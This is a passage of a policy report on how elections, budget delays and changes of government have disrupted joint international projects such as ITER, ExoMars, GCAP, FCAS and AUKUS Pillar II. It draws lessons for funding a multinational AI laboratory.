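The possibility of a new government mostly threatens agreements, but it can also be a reason to sign one. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024; journal version 2025) starts from the premise that ministers favour long-term investment but would rather their successors paid for it. A treaty lets ministers commit those successors to investing.

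Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, derives this weakness from changes of government. A party gets extra value from public money while it is in power, because it can choose what to spend it on. Call that extra value Δ per dollar, and let p be the chance that today's governing party is in power at any later date. Besides ordinary discounting, the government then multiplies everything in the future by:

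β = (1 + pΔ)/(1 + Δ)

If a dollar is worth twice as much to a party when it is in power (Δ = 1), β is 0.75 when the party has an even chance of being in power later and 0.95 when its chance is 90%. The lower β is, the more a government wants to postpone costs, and the more it gains from binding its successors.

Harstad and Kessler apply this to environmental treaties. Each member agrees to contribute what is best for the whole group, but can stay outside and benefit from the others' efforts. The largest group that holds together has m members, where m is the biggest whole number that satisfies:

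m ≤ 2 + √[1 + (1 − β²)/ε²]

Here ε is the benefit that one country's effort brings to each other country, relative to the benefit at home. Without the bias towards the present, β is 1 and at most three countries join. If β is 0.75 and each foreign country gets a tenth of the home benefit, up to eight can join. If foreign countries benefit as much as the home country, the limit is three again, because each member must then contribute a great deal for the others' benefit.

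For AI, this argument applies well to national investments that a country's own governments keep postponing, such as public compute or a testing institute. It applies much less well to a single model that all partners can use equally. Ministers might still agree to build one, but the wish to bind their successors would give them little extra reason to do so.

The same wish can make countries more willing to comply. Suppose that other members react to a violation only half the time and the ordinary discount factor is 0.9. Governments with no bias would then break the treaty, but the eight governments in the example would keep it, because a collapse would also free their own successors from it. Governments with an extreme bias would also break it, because the punishment would come too late for today's ministers to care.

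Harstad and Kessler find that more countries join if the obligations start later, because the government that signs then pays nothing. This could make a joint project easy to announce and hard to fund. The successor governments they consider have the same basic preferences as the government that signed and differ only in having to pay. A real successor may think the whole project is a mistake, and would then have good reason to renegotiate a treaty that makes it pay the entire cost.

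#### Two kinds of polarisation

*Elections and Political Polarisation* (Spycher, 2024) models successors who disagree about the goal itself. A government negotiates an emissions treaty with another country, then faces an election whose winner decides whether to ratify it. A "green" party wants deeper cuts than the median voter, and a "brown" party wants shallower ones.

A government can negotiate a consensus treaty, which either political party would ratify, or a differentiation treaty, which only one party would ratify. A differentiation treaty gives voters a clear choice but may be abandoned if the government that negotiated it loses power. Spycher suggests that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change illustrates this risk. As vice president, Al Gore helped negotiate an ambitious American target, although the administration knew the Senate would probably reject it. After Gore lost the 2000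 presidential election, George W. Bush chose not to ratify the treaty.

A green party will accept most treaties that a brown government negotiates, because it prefers a modest treaty to none, but a brown party will ratify a green government's treaty only if the two parties' views are fairly close. The green party, as the more ambitious side, therefore has to compromise more, especially when politics is polarised.

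Harstad and Kessler find that polarisation makes countries keener to join treaties, but they mean something different by the word than Spycher does. In their model, parties disagree about how to spend the rest of the budget, so each wants to protect long-term investment from the other. In Spycher's, parties disagree about the treaty itself. If all the main parties in a country want a joint AI laboratory but keep finding more urgent uses for the money, a binding agreement could help. If one of them campaigns against the laboratory, a smaller project that that party would also fund is safer than a large one it would cancel.

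A government may not want an agreement that would survive its defeat. Harstad explains that an incumbent can gain from a deliberately weak treaty whose survival depends on her re-election, because voters who like the treaty then have a reason to keep her. Before signing, partners can check for this by asking opposition parties what they would do with the agreement.

### What new governments have done with old commitments

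The best statistical evidence is more reassuring than most of the theory. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) studies two-country military alliances between 1919 and 2001. When power passed to a leader with a different base of support, such as business instead of labour, non-democracies became more likely to abandon an alliance before its planned end, but democracies did not.

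McGillivray and Smith (2004) found in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* that trade between countries stayed fairly constant when democracies changed leaders, but not when autocracies did. Democracies change leaders more often, but each change seems to disrupt trade less. Courts, parliaments and permanent officials probably help, since they remain in place after an election.

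Neither result transfers easily to a joint AI project. An alliance can cost little in a year without a war, so a new government saves little by leaving it, whereas a laboratory needs funding every year. Leeds and colleagues also measured whether alliances ended early, but a project can continue and still lose a third of its budget or spend a year under review. And governments choose which alliances to sign, so the sample may leave out many that a change of power would have ended.

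Later research gives some reason for caution about democracies too. Spycher cites 2021 work by Perrings and colleagues, which found that polarisation between parties weakens a country's commitment to environmental agreements. Environmental agreements are closer to a joint project than the average alliance is, because they require continued domestic spending or regulation.

The famous American reversals may also share a lack of legislative backing. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Barack Obama entered both the Iran deal and the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Trump threatened to end NAFTA, the North American trade agreement that Congress had put into law, but renegotiated it instead. Four cases from one country cannot prove that a legislative vote protects a commitment, and presidents may avoid such a vote precisely when an agreement has too little support to last.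 Whether or not the vote itself protects a commitment, a signature that a country's legislature has not backed gives its partners a poor basis for a ten-year project.

### Is it better if partners vote at different times?

Different election dates spread out changes of government but don't reduce their number. Suppose five countries each vote every four years and half of all elections bring in a new government. The group will average two and a half changes of government every four years, whether the countries vote together or separately.

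If all five countries hold elections on the same day, there is a 50% chance that at least three governments change at once. If the elections are evenly spaced, no more than one government changes at a time, and the four that already know the project can explain it to the new one. They may also be able to cover a missing payment for a few months. If the partners contribute equally, losing one leaves a 20% budget gap, and losing three leaves a 60% gap.

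Spacing elections out causes more delay when every partner must agree to a decision. Suppose each new government spends six months reviewing the project and approves nothing in the meantime. With evenly spaced elections, at least one partner is reviewing the project for an average of 15 months in every 48, or 31% of the time. If all five vote together, their reviews overlap and take up only about 12% of the time. These delays add to the slowdown before elections.

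Staggered elections suit a project that mainly needs to keep running, while simultaneous elections suit one that often needs unanimous decisions. Neither fits an AI laboratory well, because it needs steady funding but may also have to change its plans several times within one electoral cycle. If partners can continue routine work without a new vote by every government, they keep more of the continuity that staggered elections provide and need unanimous agreement less often.

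If each of the five elections has a 5% chance of leading to a withdrawal, the chance of losing at least two partners in a cycle is 2.3%, whether the elections are held together or on separate dates. Separate dates give the remaining members more time to respond, but this helps only if they can replace the money from the first partner to leave, or persuade it to return, before the next leaves.

Actual calendars fall between these extremes. If each of the four EFAI founders that vote in 2027 had an independent 50% chance of changing its governing party, there would be a 69% chance of at least two changes during the laboratory's first year. The elections are far enough apart to cause separate interruptions, but the project may not have time to recover from one before the next.

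## What happens when one partner's budget fails

A joint project can lose a partner's money while the government that promised it is still in office and still wants to pay. The best-documented case is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement came into force, Congress approved no money for that year's US contribution, although President George W. Bush had requested $160 million and nobody in Congress had objected to the project.

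### From signature to payment

After a partner signs an agreement, its funding usually has to go through authorisation, appropriation and contract before any money is paid. A promise can stall at any of these steps, or before the signature takes legal effect. The ITER partners signed their agreement in November 2006, but it came into force only eleven months later, once all of them had ratified or approved it. Until then, they had agreed to follow it as far as their own laws allowed.

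In the United States, an authorisation is a law that permits a programme and sets conditions for it, usually without providing money. Congress authorised participation in ITER in 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) lists conditions of that authorisation, including that the United States must not pay for cost overruns on components made in other countries.

Even a firm promise of funding needs a separate appropriations vote, usually every year, and one Congress cannot make the next provide the money. After the vote, the executive may still be slow to release the funds or try to withhold them. When Congress rejected most of the Trump administration's proposed science cuts for 2026, it added safeguards to help ensure that agencies spent the money as intended, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

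Finally, an agency commits money when it signs a contract but pays suppliers as they do the work, and this lag can protect a project. Figures in the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request, *Fusion Energy Sciences*, show that Congress had appropriated about $2.91 billion for ITER by September 2024. The department had committed all of it, but only $2.39 billion of the work was complete. The remaining $520 million could have kept some work going through a bad budget year. A new project lacks this protection because it has barely begun to place orders.

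### Why stopgap budgets exclude new projects

Congress last passed all its regular spending bills on time for fiscal year 1997. When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that lets agencies keep spending at roughly the previous year's rate. These laws normally forbid "new starts", projects that had no money the year before. A new project has no previous rate to continue, and, more importantly, starting one would pre-empt the decision that Congress has postponed. Congress can make exceptions, but a project's supporters have to get them written into the temporary law.

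Projects already running can also suffer, especially if they were about to grow. The U.S. administration requested $214.5 million for ITER in fiscal year 2009, which works out to about $89 million over five months. Congress made about $20.5 million available for the first five months, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *NRC Committee Reviews DOE Fusion Plan* (2008).

The wait for a full budget is often long. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) records that the president signed the 2026 act funding the Energy Department on 23 January 2026, 16 weeks into the fiscal year. With a similar delay, the US money for the laboratory agreed on 1 December in the earlier example would take almost fourteen months to arrive instead of ten.

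Elections can prolong the wait because Congress often leaves final budget decisions until afterwards. It finished the 2009 budget in March 2009, after Barack Obama had taken office. The bills for fiscal year 2027 are also late. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of them on 12 November, nine days after the midterm elections. Chuck Fleischmann, a Republican congressman, said in October that he expected the energy bill to pass before 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

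European governments have similar rules. When Germany starts a year without a budget, its constitution lets the government meet existing obligations and continue projects parliament has already funded, but leaves little room for new ones. After the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, Germany worked under these rules until autumn 2025. France also began 2025 without a budget and adopted one in February. Both countries are founders of EFAI, the European AI laboratory, so a similar gap in 2027 could coincide with its opening.

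### Promises that depend on available funds

Governments can account for these risks in the agreement by including an availability-of-funds clause, which makes a state's contribution depend on its legislature approving the money. For example, Article 15 of the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station makes each partner's financial obligations "subject to its funding procedures and the availability of appropriated funds".

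The article also requires each partner to make its best efforts to get the funds approved. A partner whose funding problems may affect its responsibilities must notify and consult the other space agencies. So a government that asks its legislature for the money, fails to get it and tells its partners has probably met its obligations, even though it has paid nothing.

Such a clause lets a government sign before its legislature has approved the money. In principle, it also gives partners early warning. But those partners bear the financial risk, and the usefulness of the duty to consult depends on how much time it gives them to find a replacement.

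The 29 articles of the ITER agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), contain no clause of this kind. Its absence seems to have made the cut more serious legally without preventing it. The US Energy Department's own Office of Science wrote in *Impacts of H.R. 2764, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008* that the United States "defaults on its commitments". With the space station's wording, the same cut might have counted as a funding problem to discuss with the partners, but the money would still have been missing.

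### ITER's missing $160 million

ITER's partners had reason to worry about the United States before 2007. Congress refused in 1998 to keep funding the project's design phase, and the country left. It returned in 2003. (Physics Today's *US falters on commitments to international science projects* (2008) dates the departure to 1999, when the last US work ended.)

A dispute over who would pay broke out again in 2005, before the new agreement was ready. *Iter funding eliminated* (Dawson, 2005) reported that the House of Representatives had voted to remove ITER's funding for the following year and to bar the United States from joining until March 2006. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chair of the House science committee, proposed the amendment. He supported ITER but wanted the administration to explain where the estimated $1 billion US share would come from. The Energy Department had proposed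 to find much of the money by cutting domestic fusion research, against its own advisers' recommendation. The proposed ban would have expired before the partners signed the agreement in November 2006.

The US budget request for fiscal year 2008 would have raised ITER's funding from $60 million to $160 million, or 37% of the US fusion budget. AIP's *ITER* (2008) reports that the appropriations committees of both chambers recommended the full fusion budget in June 2007, although the House committee complained that ITER's growth was squeezing other research. The final act, in December, provided nothing for the US contribution and $10.7 million for related research and development. Congress also barred the Department of Energy from moving money from other fusion programmes to restore the contribution.

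The ITER cut came from a budget dispute that had little to do with fusion. Bush had threatened to reject spending above his limits, and congressional leaders had to make late cuts. According to Physics Today, they retaliated by cutting one of the president's own priorities, the increases he had requested for basic research. Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, called the decision on ITER "a bizarre act" and pointed out that Congress had never voted on a separate energy bill.

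The annual budget was only part of the cause. Albrecht Wagner, who directed a German particle physics laboratory, said that Germany also votes its budgets every year or two, but that its parliamentary committees consult the affected agencies before making cuts. The yearly vote let Congress cancel the contribution, and a quarrel with the president gave it a reason to do so. A multi-year appropriation would have removed that opportunity, while an earlier warning to the Energy Department might have been enough to prevent the mistake.

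#### A threatened bill for $750 million

In April 2008, Senator Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, whose state hosts the US ITER office, warned Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice that missing the $160 million payment might cost the country $750 million. Rice replied that the administration supported ITER and hoped for full funding, according to AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default*. A 2008 press release, *Senators Urge Support for ITER*, attributed the possible cost of "over $750 million" to a default clause.

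The agreement's main articles give no such figure, but they make a departing member responsible for its full share of construction. The senators' number may be an estimate of what the United States still owed, in which case it was the cost of leaving the project, not a fine for one missed year. ITER's partners never tested the threat, because US funding resumed.

#### What the cut delayed

Raymond Orbach, the US Energy Department's under secretary for science, told ITER's director-general, Kaname Ikeda, in January 2008 that the United States would defer its cash payment, postpone some design work and not start buying components that take a long time to make. An ITER spokesman said the main problem was late equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter*. Ikeda expected only a minimal delay to the reactor.

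Ikeda may well have been right. ITER is now many years late, with full operation planned for 2039, but the Congressional Research Service attributes the delay to difficult engineering, the division of components among many partners, management problems, rising costs and the pandemic. In 2008 most of the American hardware was not due for years. A similar cut during final assembly could have done far more damage.

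The immediate threat was to the project's staff. The Department of Energy expected to lay off up to 40 people at its laboratories, but managed to keep a core team together. AIP's *Success* (2008) reported that Bush signed an additional spending bill on 30 June 2008. The bill gave ITER $15.5 million, bringing the year's total to $26.1 million, or 16% of the original request. According to DOE Office of Science's *Allocation of $62,500,000 FY 2008 Emergency Supplemental Funding* (2008), the extra money removed the need for unpaid leave and redundancies. Funding did not recover until the full 2009 budget, when the annual US contribution rose from $37 million to $180 million in 2023 prices.

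It has fluctuated since then, from $255 million in 2014 to $62 million in 2017 and $280 million in 2020, also in 2023 prices. Suppliers can plan for small orders more easily than for orders that quadruple in three years.

#### The position in 2026

The president and Congress have now swapped sides on funding ITER. The administration requested $77.5 million for 2026, and Congress provided $170.7 million. For 2027, the administration again wants $77.5 million, while the House Appropriations Committee recommends $171 million. The White House calls ITER "overbudget" and would spend the savings on domestic fusion technology.

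The department's request includes no cash for the ITER organisation in 2027, and its accounts show no new cash appropriation for 2026 either. The United States plans to contribute $1.31 billion in cash to construction, and would pay $703 million of that after 2027. Work on American components continues. Five of the seven central magnet modules, which include a spare, had reached France by the end of fiscal year 2025, and the department expected to deliver the other two in 2026.

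The administration's lower request would make it very hard to finish on time. The department expects to complete its hardware in late 2039 and would still need $3.15 billion after 2027 to reach its planned total of $6.5 billion. Over twelve budgets, that is about $262 million a year, or $149 million if the project needs none of its $1.36 billion reserve. The House committee's figure is between those two amounts, and the administration's is about half the smaller one.

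This is mainly a disagreement about whether ITER deserves the money, since the administration is reassessing the project's place in US fusion strategy. Coordinating budget dates better would not settle it. The 2008 cut was different because both sides wanted the project to continue.

### Losing two partners in a month

Britain and the United States cut funding for the International Linear Collider (ILC) in December 2007. The ILC was a proposed particle accelerator with no host country or binding construction agreement. Britain's research funding council, short of money for the next three years, announced on 11 December that it would stop investing in the project. Later that month, the US act that cut funding for ITER also provided only $15 million of the $60 million requested for the ILC.

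The $15 million was a quarter of the request, and the fiscal year was already almost a quarter over. A laboratory that had been spending at the requested rate would already have used nearly all of its share. The United States supplied about 30% of the ILC's worldwide research funding, but Barry Barish, who led the design effort, expected the work to continue "though with some holes". US funding returned to its 2007 level of $35 million the next year.

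Britain's three-year budget gave the ILC no more protection than the annual American one. A longer budget protects projects that get into it, but a project left out may have to wait years for another chance. The two cuts had separate causes, so matching the countries' fiscal years would not have prevented them.

Barish thought the ITER cut did more harm to America's chances of hosting the ILC than the cut to the ILC itself, because it made the country look unreliable. The ILC remains unbuilt, probably more because of its cost and doubts about what it would discover than because of these cuts.

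#### ExoMars and the cost of finding another partner

ExoMars, a European programme to look for signs of life on Mars, lost its main partner before launch. NASA had agreed in 2009 to provide rockets and help land a rover, but withdrew in February 2012 because its planetary science budget was under pressure. The European Space Agency (ESA) replaced NASA with Russia, which supplied the rocket for an orbiter launched in 2016 and was to provide the rover's launch and landing platform.

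Cooperation with Russia filled the gap left by NASA's withdrawal, but ESA ended it after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Technical difficulties and the pandemic had already delayed the rover. In 2024, NASA agreed to provide a launch in 2028, ten years after the original date, and to supply landing engines and small radioactive heaters. Most of the ten-year delay had causes other than NASA's withdrawal. But Mars and Earth line up for a launch only about every 26 months, so even a short funding gap can delay a project by more than two years.

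The new partnership still depends on Washington's annual budget. The administration's 2026 request would have ended NASA's contribution, but Congress rejected most of the proposed NASA cuts. For 2027, the administration requested $18.8 billion for NASA and the House Appropriations Committee approved $24.4 billion, the same as in 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The committee included $300 million for Mars exploration but approved only $6 billion for science, $1.3 billion less than the current level. Congress can therefore reject the president's proposed cut to NASA and still leave less money for missions like this one.

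### When one partner's shortfall delays everyone

ITER and ExoMars both rely on in-kind contributions, in which a partner supplies parts or services instead of money. Legislatures favor such contributions because much of the spending is domestic. In-kind contributions also limit how much one partner's cost increases affect the others. If an American component becomes more expensive, the United States normally pays the difference.

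Delays spread much more easily when partners contribute parts instead of cash. Suppose seven partners each supply one essential part, and each has an independent 10% chance of delivering a year late. The chance that at least one part is late is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Partners who deliver on time may have to pay their staff and store their equipment while they wait. If a late partner owed cash instead, the project would be short of some money that year but could choose which work to postpone.

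A partner's share of the cost is a poor guide to how long it can delay a project. The United States paid only about 5% of the cost of the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer, a $1.5 billion particle detector built by 16 countries for the space station. But it controlled the shuttle that was to carry the detector there. NASA took the detector off the launch schedule in 2006, after the Columbia disaster left fewer shuttle flights, and it did not reach the station until 2011.

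In-kind contributions limit the damage from a shortfall when the missing part is not needed yet, when the project can run without it, or when somebody else can make it. When ITER faced a shortfall in 2008, it did not yet need the missing parts. Its governing council can also transfer a component from one member to another if both agree. This is easier for a standard pump than for a magnet that only one factory has learned to build, and the new supplier needs its own appropriation.

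### Which of these problems would affect joint AI projects

The public contribution to EFAI, 100 million GPU hours a year, is also in kind. However, GPU hours from different partners are often interchangeable, unlike reactor parts. If the seven states gave equal shares and one gave nothing, the laboratory would still have about 86 million hours. It could run fewer experiments or use private money to rent more compute.

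A joint training run could survive the loss of a partner in the same way, if it can use several sites. Suppose seven equal partners start a 90-day run and one leaves after 30 days. The other six would need 70 days to do the remaining 60 days of work, so the model would be ten days late. Developers regularly save a model's progress during training, so they would lose little work. This calculation assumes that the software can move the work between sites without slowing down, which is difficult when the sites have different chips or slow connections.

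If the partners train the model at one large data centre, the host country's budget matters far more than the others', because a failure to pay for electricity or staff could stop the whole run. A budget failure could also prevent the others from finishing if it hits a partner with sole responsibility for a necessary step, such as security approval or safety testing before release. The cost of that step might be tiny, like the US share of the particle detector.

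Compute is also more vulnerable to late funding than fusion hardware is. A magnet that arrives a year late can still go into the reactor, but if one partner's money is late, computers that the others have already paid for may stand idle. The unused GPU hours cannot be recovered, and the chips lose value quickly.

The ban on new starts would apply to a joint AI project with US funding, and Congress may not fund a project even if its technology is popular. The Energy Department requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology in 2027, to be funded with unspent infrastructure money. The House committee's report doesn't mention or fund the office, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate could still provide the money, but a foreign partner would be unwise to order chips based on the request alone.

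Staff may be the hardest loss to repair. The United States kept its core ITER team through six months of uncertainty, partly because few other employers were building giant fusion reactors. AI researchers have many other offers. If a joint laboratory misses a few months' pay, the people who know how to use its compute could leave before the next budget restores it.

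## Joint military programmes: GCAP, FCAS and AUKUS

Three military programmes can help test how much trouble mismatched calendars cause. The fighter projects GCAP and FCAS and the technology half of the AUKUS pact each had three partner countries, and all ran into late budgets, changes of leader or policy reviews. By December 2026, GCAP had a multibillion-pound design contract, while FCAS no longer included a fighter. AUKUS had taken almost five years to choose its first major technology project.

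All three programmes include some AI. The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) is developing a fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan want in service in 2035. Its AI should combine readings from many sensors into one picture (sensor fusion), advise the pilot and work with drones, according to 24 Kanal's *Великобритания, Италия и Япония выделили 4,6 миллиарда фунтов на истребитель шестого поколения*. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was to give Germany, France and Spain a fighter, uncrewed aircraft called remote carriers, and a secure network called a "combat cloud". Aircraft, drones and sensors would share data through this network, and AI would help sort it. Pillar I of AUKUS, a 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II develops other military technology, including AI and autonomous vehicles.

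The partners in each fighter programme argued mostly about money and the aircraft, and much less about AI. But they had to fund and control one very expensive project together, as the partners in a joint AI laboratory would.

### GCAP and Britain's late investment plan

The three GCAP governments pay for the design through a joint body, the GCAP Agency. The agency places the main contracts with Edgewing, a company owned equally by BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and JAIEC of Japan. Edgewing then hires the groups of firms that make the electronics and the engines. The agency can't safely order a year and a half of work while one government doesn't know what it can spend, and Edgewing and the firms it hires have to wait until the agency signs.

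That government was Britain's in the winter of 2025–26. It had decided to settle its major military purchases together in a Defence Investment Plan. Breaking Defense reported that the plan was first promised for autumn 2025, but the government did not publish it until 30 June 2026. *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026) describes a long fight over money between generals and politicians. Francis Tusa, who edits the British site Defence Analysis, told Kington that the defence ministry had wanted £28 billion and received £15 billion. The government still had to find £4.7 billion of that in the year's budget, and the ministry had to save another £10.7 billion. John Healey resigned as defence secretary in June over the spending commitments and later returned to government as treasury minister, according to El Balad's *الجارديان*, a summary of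 a Guardian article.

GCAP needed very little of the money in dispute. The investment plan covers £298 billion of defence spending over four years, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*. If Britain pays a third of the contract that the partners eventually signed, its share is about £1.5 billion, or about 0.5% of that total. Ministers could have approved that part early, but they may have hesitated because each early approval would have left less for the programmes still awaiting approval.

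The partners eventually did part of this in April 2026, when they signed a stopgap contract, which keeps work going for a short time until a partner approves long-term funding. It was worth £686 million over three months, or £229 million a month. The contract that followed was worth £256 million a month, so Edgewing could probably work at close to full pace during the stopgap. The less visible damage is that a company with three months of money will hesitate to hire permanent staff or order parts that take years to make.

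The stopgap ran out on 30 June, the day Britain published its plan. The plan committed £8.6 billion to the fighter over four years, more than the roughly £6 billion Tusa had expected. Three days later the agency gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion. The contract will pay for setting the aircraft's key requirements and for testing, according to the UK government's *Over £4 billion invested in next-generation fighter jet with new international contract*.

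Britain's investment plan was a policy review with no legal deadline, so a dispute over the total for defence could delay it for as long as ministers allowed. Neither an election date nor the fiscal year explains the delay, because Britain need not hold a general election until 2029 and its government already had a multi-year spending review. Italy and Japan had no part in the dispute, but it affected them because their contract depended on the plan, which had to settle almost everything else at the same time.

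#### How Japan and Italy pushed, and what a new prime minister changed

Japan objected most. It is anxious to have the new jet flying by 2035, and *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) reports that Japan's prime minister threatened to pull out of a visit to Britain before the G7 summit in June. According to Tusa, the alternative was a trip to see the French. The visit went ahead, and during it Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, signed a commitment to find the funds. The Italians were irritated too, but Tusa mentions no similar threat from them.

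The threat probably worked because it gave Starmer a deadline. A cancelled visit would have embarrassed him in a way voters could understand, unlike a late annex to a defence plan. But the stopgap contract was also about to expire, and it's impossible to tell which deadline mattered more. A partner can't use this kind of pressure often. Everyone involved knew that Japan's only obvious alternative was to start again with another partner.

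Starmer was already about to leave office when he published the plan, which bound his successor to an expensive decision. Waiting another few months for his successor to decide would have meant another stopgap. Andy Burnham, who replaced him, has since gone further by proposing that Germany take part in GCAP. He made the proposal on 8 October, during his first official visit to Berlin as prime minister, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *GCAP : Londres propose à l’Allemagne de rejoindre le programme* (2026).

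So the change of prime minister seems to have caused no extra delay and may have sped up the decision. However, it was an easy test because Burnham and Starmer belong to the same party. Changes of governing party have disrupted military aircraft programmes much more. Hayward, in *Britain and the Political Economy of European Military Aerospace Collaboration, 1960–2023*, describes how a newly elected Labour government cancelled several in 1964–65.

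The next contract will be harder to time, because the July contract pays for work until about the end of 2027 and Italy must hold a general election by December of that year. If the partners wait until the last moment, they will need Italy's signature during an election campaign or coalition talks. They can avoid this by settling the terms in the first half of 2027 or by agreeing on another stopgap in advance.

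GCAP's target date is still 2035. The programme has finished its first concept assessment and begun the design phase, and Edgewing plans to open a centre in Japan early in 2027, according to Report's *Japan-UK-Italy venture to open fighter development center in Japan in 2027* (2026). The unchanged official date is weak evidence that the delay did no harm, because it is nine years away and programmes tend to admit a slip only when they can no longer hide it.

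### Why FCAS lost its fighter

Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched FCAS in July 2017. Spain joined later, and estimates of the total cost passed €100 billion. In June 2026 Macron and Friedrich Merz, the second chancellor after Merkel, abandoned the joint fighter. Bluewin (2026) reported that they had concluded the two main companies, Dassault Aviation of France and the European group Airbus, would never agree.

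Under a 2019 agreement, Dassault would lead the fighter, and Airbus would lead the remote carriers and the combat cloud. The companies expected a first test aircraft to fly in 2026. Disputes began over workshare, the division of contracts and technical tasks among partner countries' firms. Airbus represented both German and Spanish industry, so equal shares for the three countries would give it two-thirds of the work on an aircraft that Dassault was supposed to lead. Dassault wanted effective control and a larger share, and Germany insisted on the existing agreements.

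They also fought over intellectual property, meaning who could use the designs and know-how afterwards. Dassault can build a fighter without partners and had reason to fear training a competitor. Airbus and the German government did not want to pay for an aircraft that German firms couldn't later modify or learn from.

The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needs one that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Germany needs neither capability, and *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reports that Merz openly questioned whether his air force needed a new crewed fighter at all. Engineers can sometimes design one aircraft to meet both countries' needs, but the country that doesn't want the extra features is likely to get a heavier or more expensive aircraft.

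#### Did elections or budgets add delay?

Elections overlapped with the longest gap in FCAS funding, but they explain little of it. The German parliament's budget committee approved about €4.5 billion for the next phases on 23 June 2021, in the last regular sitting week before that year's election. The governments did not award the first of the resulting contracts, worth €3.2 billion, until December 2022, almost 18 months later. In between, Germany voted and took ten weeks to form a coalition, and France elected a president and a parliament.

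German funding was available throughout, but Dassault and Airbus did not agree on who would control the fighter's design until late 2022. The contract followed within weeks of their agreement. The approaching election had, if anything, sped up the German budget decision, because committee members knew that a new parliament might take months to consider it.

Politics were less stable in the project's final year. Merz took office in May 2025 after an early election. France changed its prime minister that September and its defence minister in October, and it began 2026 without a full budget. Merz and Macron had promised to decide the fighter's future by the end of 2025, but they postponed the decision. French instability may well have caused some of the delay. But neither country held a national election in the first half of 2026, and both leaders failed to rescue the project despite months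 of trying.

If Germany and France had voted on the same day and shared a fiscal year, Dassault would still have wanted control, and France would still have needed a jet for its carrier. Better timing would hardly have prevented the failure, though it might have brought it forward by a few months, which would have been of some use.

The existing development contracts were due to run out in 2026, and German and Spanish companies were asking for continued government money (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). The leaders could postpone a choice only until these contracts expired. After that, they would have had to pay for a new phase of a project whose main contractors were deadlocked over who was in charge.

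Governments share responsibility for the collapse of FCAS, because they set the military requirements and let the programme start without settling who would own what. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, has blamed the companies. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* reports that in November he told French and German members of parliament that governments were not responsible. But he partly admitted the point about ownership when he said that the founders had paid too little attention to organisation and contracts.

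#### What remains of the combat cloud

Macron confirmed in July that work would continue on the FCAS combat cloud, the part of the programme with the most obvious role for AI, but not on the joint fighter or engine. Soon afterwards the French engine maker Safran ended its joint work with MTU of Germany, El Balad reports. Officials also looked for a way to keep the FCAS name for the remaining work, which would spare Macron from declaring the whole project dead.

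The cloud is easier to share because each country can connect its own aircraft to it. France now plans a national fighter that can fly conventional missions in 2040. Its air force chief, Jérôme Bellanger, still wants to "absolutely continue" the cloud with Germany and others, so that their aircraft can fight together, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). He and his German counterpart favour common operational requirements for the cloud, but they are still arguing for them nine years after the launch, which suggests that much of the work lies ahead. A shared network also raises its own disputes, such as who may see which data and whose encryption everyone must use.

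Dividing a project into separate parts therefore limits the damage from a failure, as it did when ITER's partners lost American money before they needed the American components. FCAS shows that it also has a political benefit. When the fighter failed, Macron and Merz could drop it without ending every other form of cooperation. Partners who build a single AI model have no equivalent of the FCAS combat cloud to fall back on unless they have also agreed on shared data, software or testing methods that each could use alone.

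### AUKUS Pillar II: new leaders, reviews and very little money

Scott Morrison of Australia, Boris Johnson of Britain and Joe Biden of the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Morrison lost an election the following May, Johnson's party forced him out that summer, and Biden left office in January 2025. AUKUS Pillar II did not stall early, which suggests that joint projects do not depend on their founders staying in office.

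The AUKUS AI trials went ahead anyway. The first took place in Britain in April 2023, after two of the three founding leaders had left office. The partners operated AI-equipped air and ground vehicles as a swarm that detected and tracked military targets, and they retrained the vehicles' AI in flight as the mission changed, according to the UK government's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). In a later trial in Australia, American and British robotic vehicles carried out missions such as scouting a route while Australian teams attacked them with jamming, lasers and false satellite-navigation signals. The aim was to find and fix weaknesses, according to the UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*.

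In a third trial, held in the United States in 2024, several drones from each country flew in the same airspace. A joint team retrained AI models and loaded them onto the drones, which helped a human operator find and destroy targets on the ground. This cooperation is closer to joint AI development than anything in the fighter programmes.

But the trials did not lead quickly to equipment. In December 2023, the three defence ministers said they intended to build the technology into national programmes during 2024. In August 2024, the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* still said this would happen once the technology was proven. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission*, written almost four years after the pact began, identified only a few achievements, including an algorithm that helps the three countries' patrol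 aircraft share information about submarines.

#### What changes of government cost

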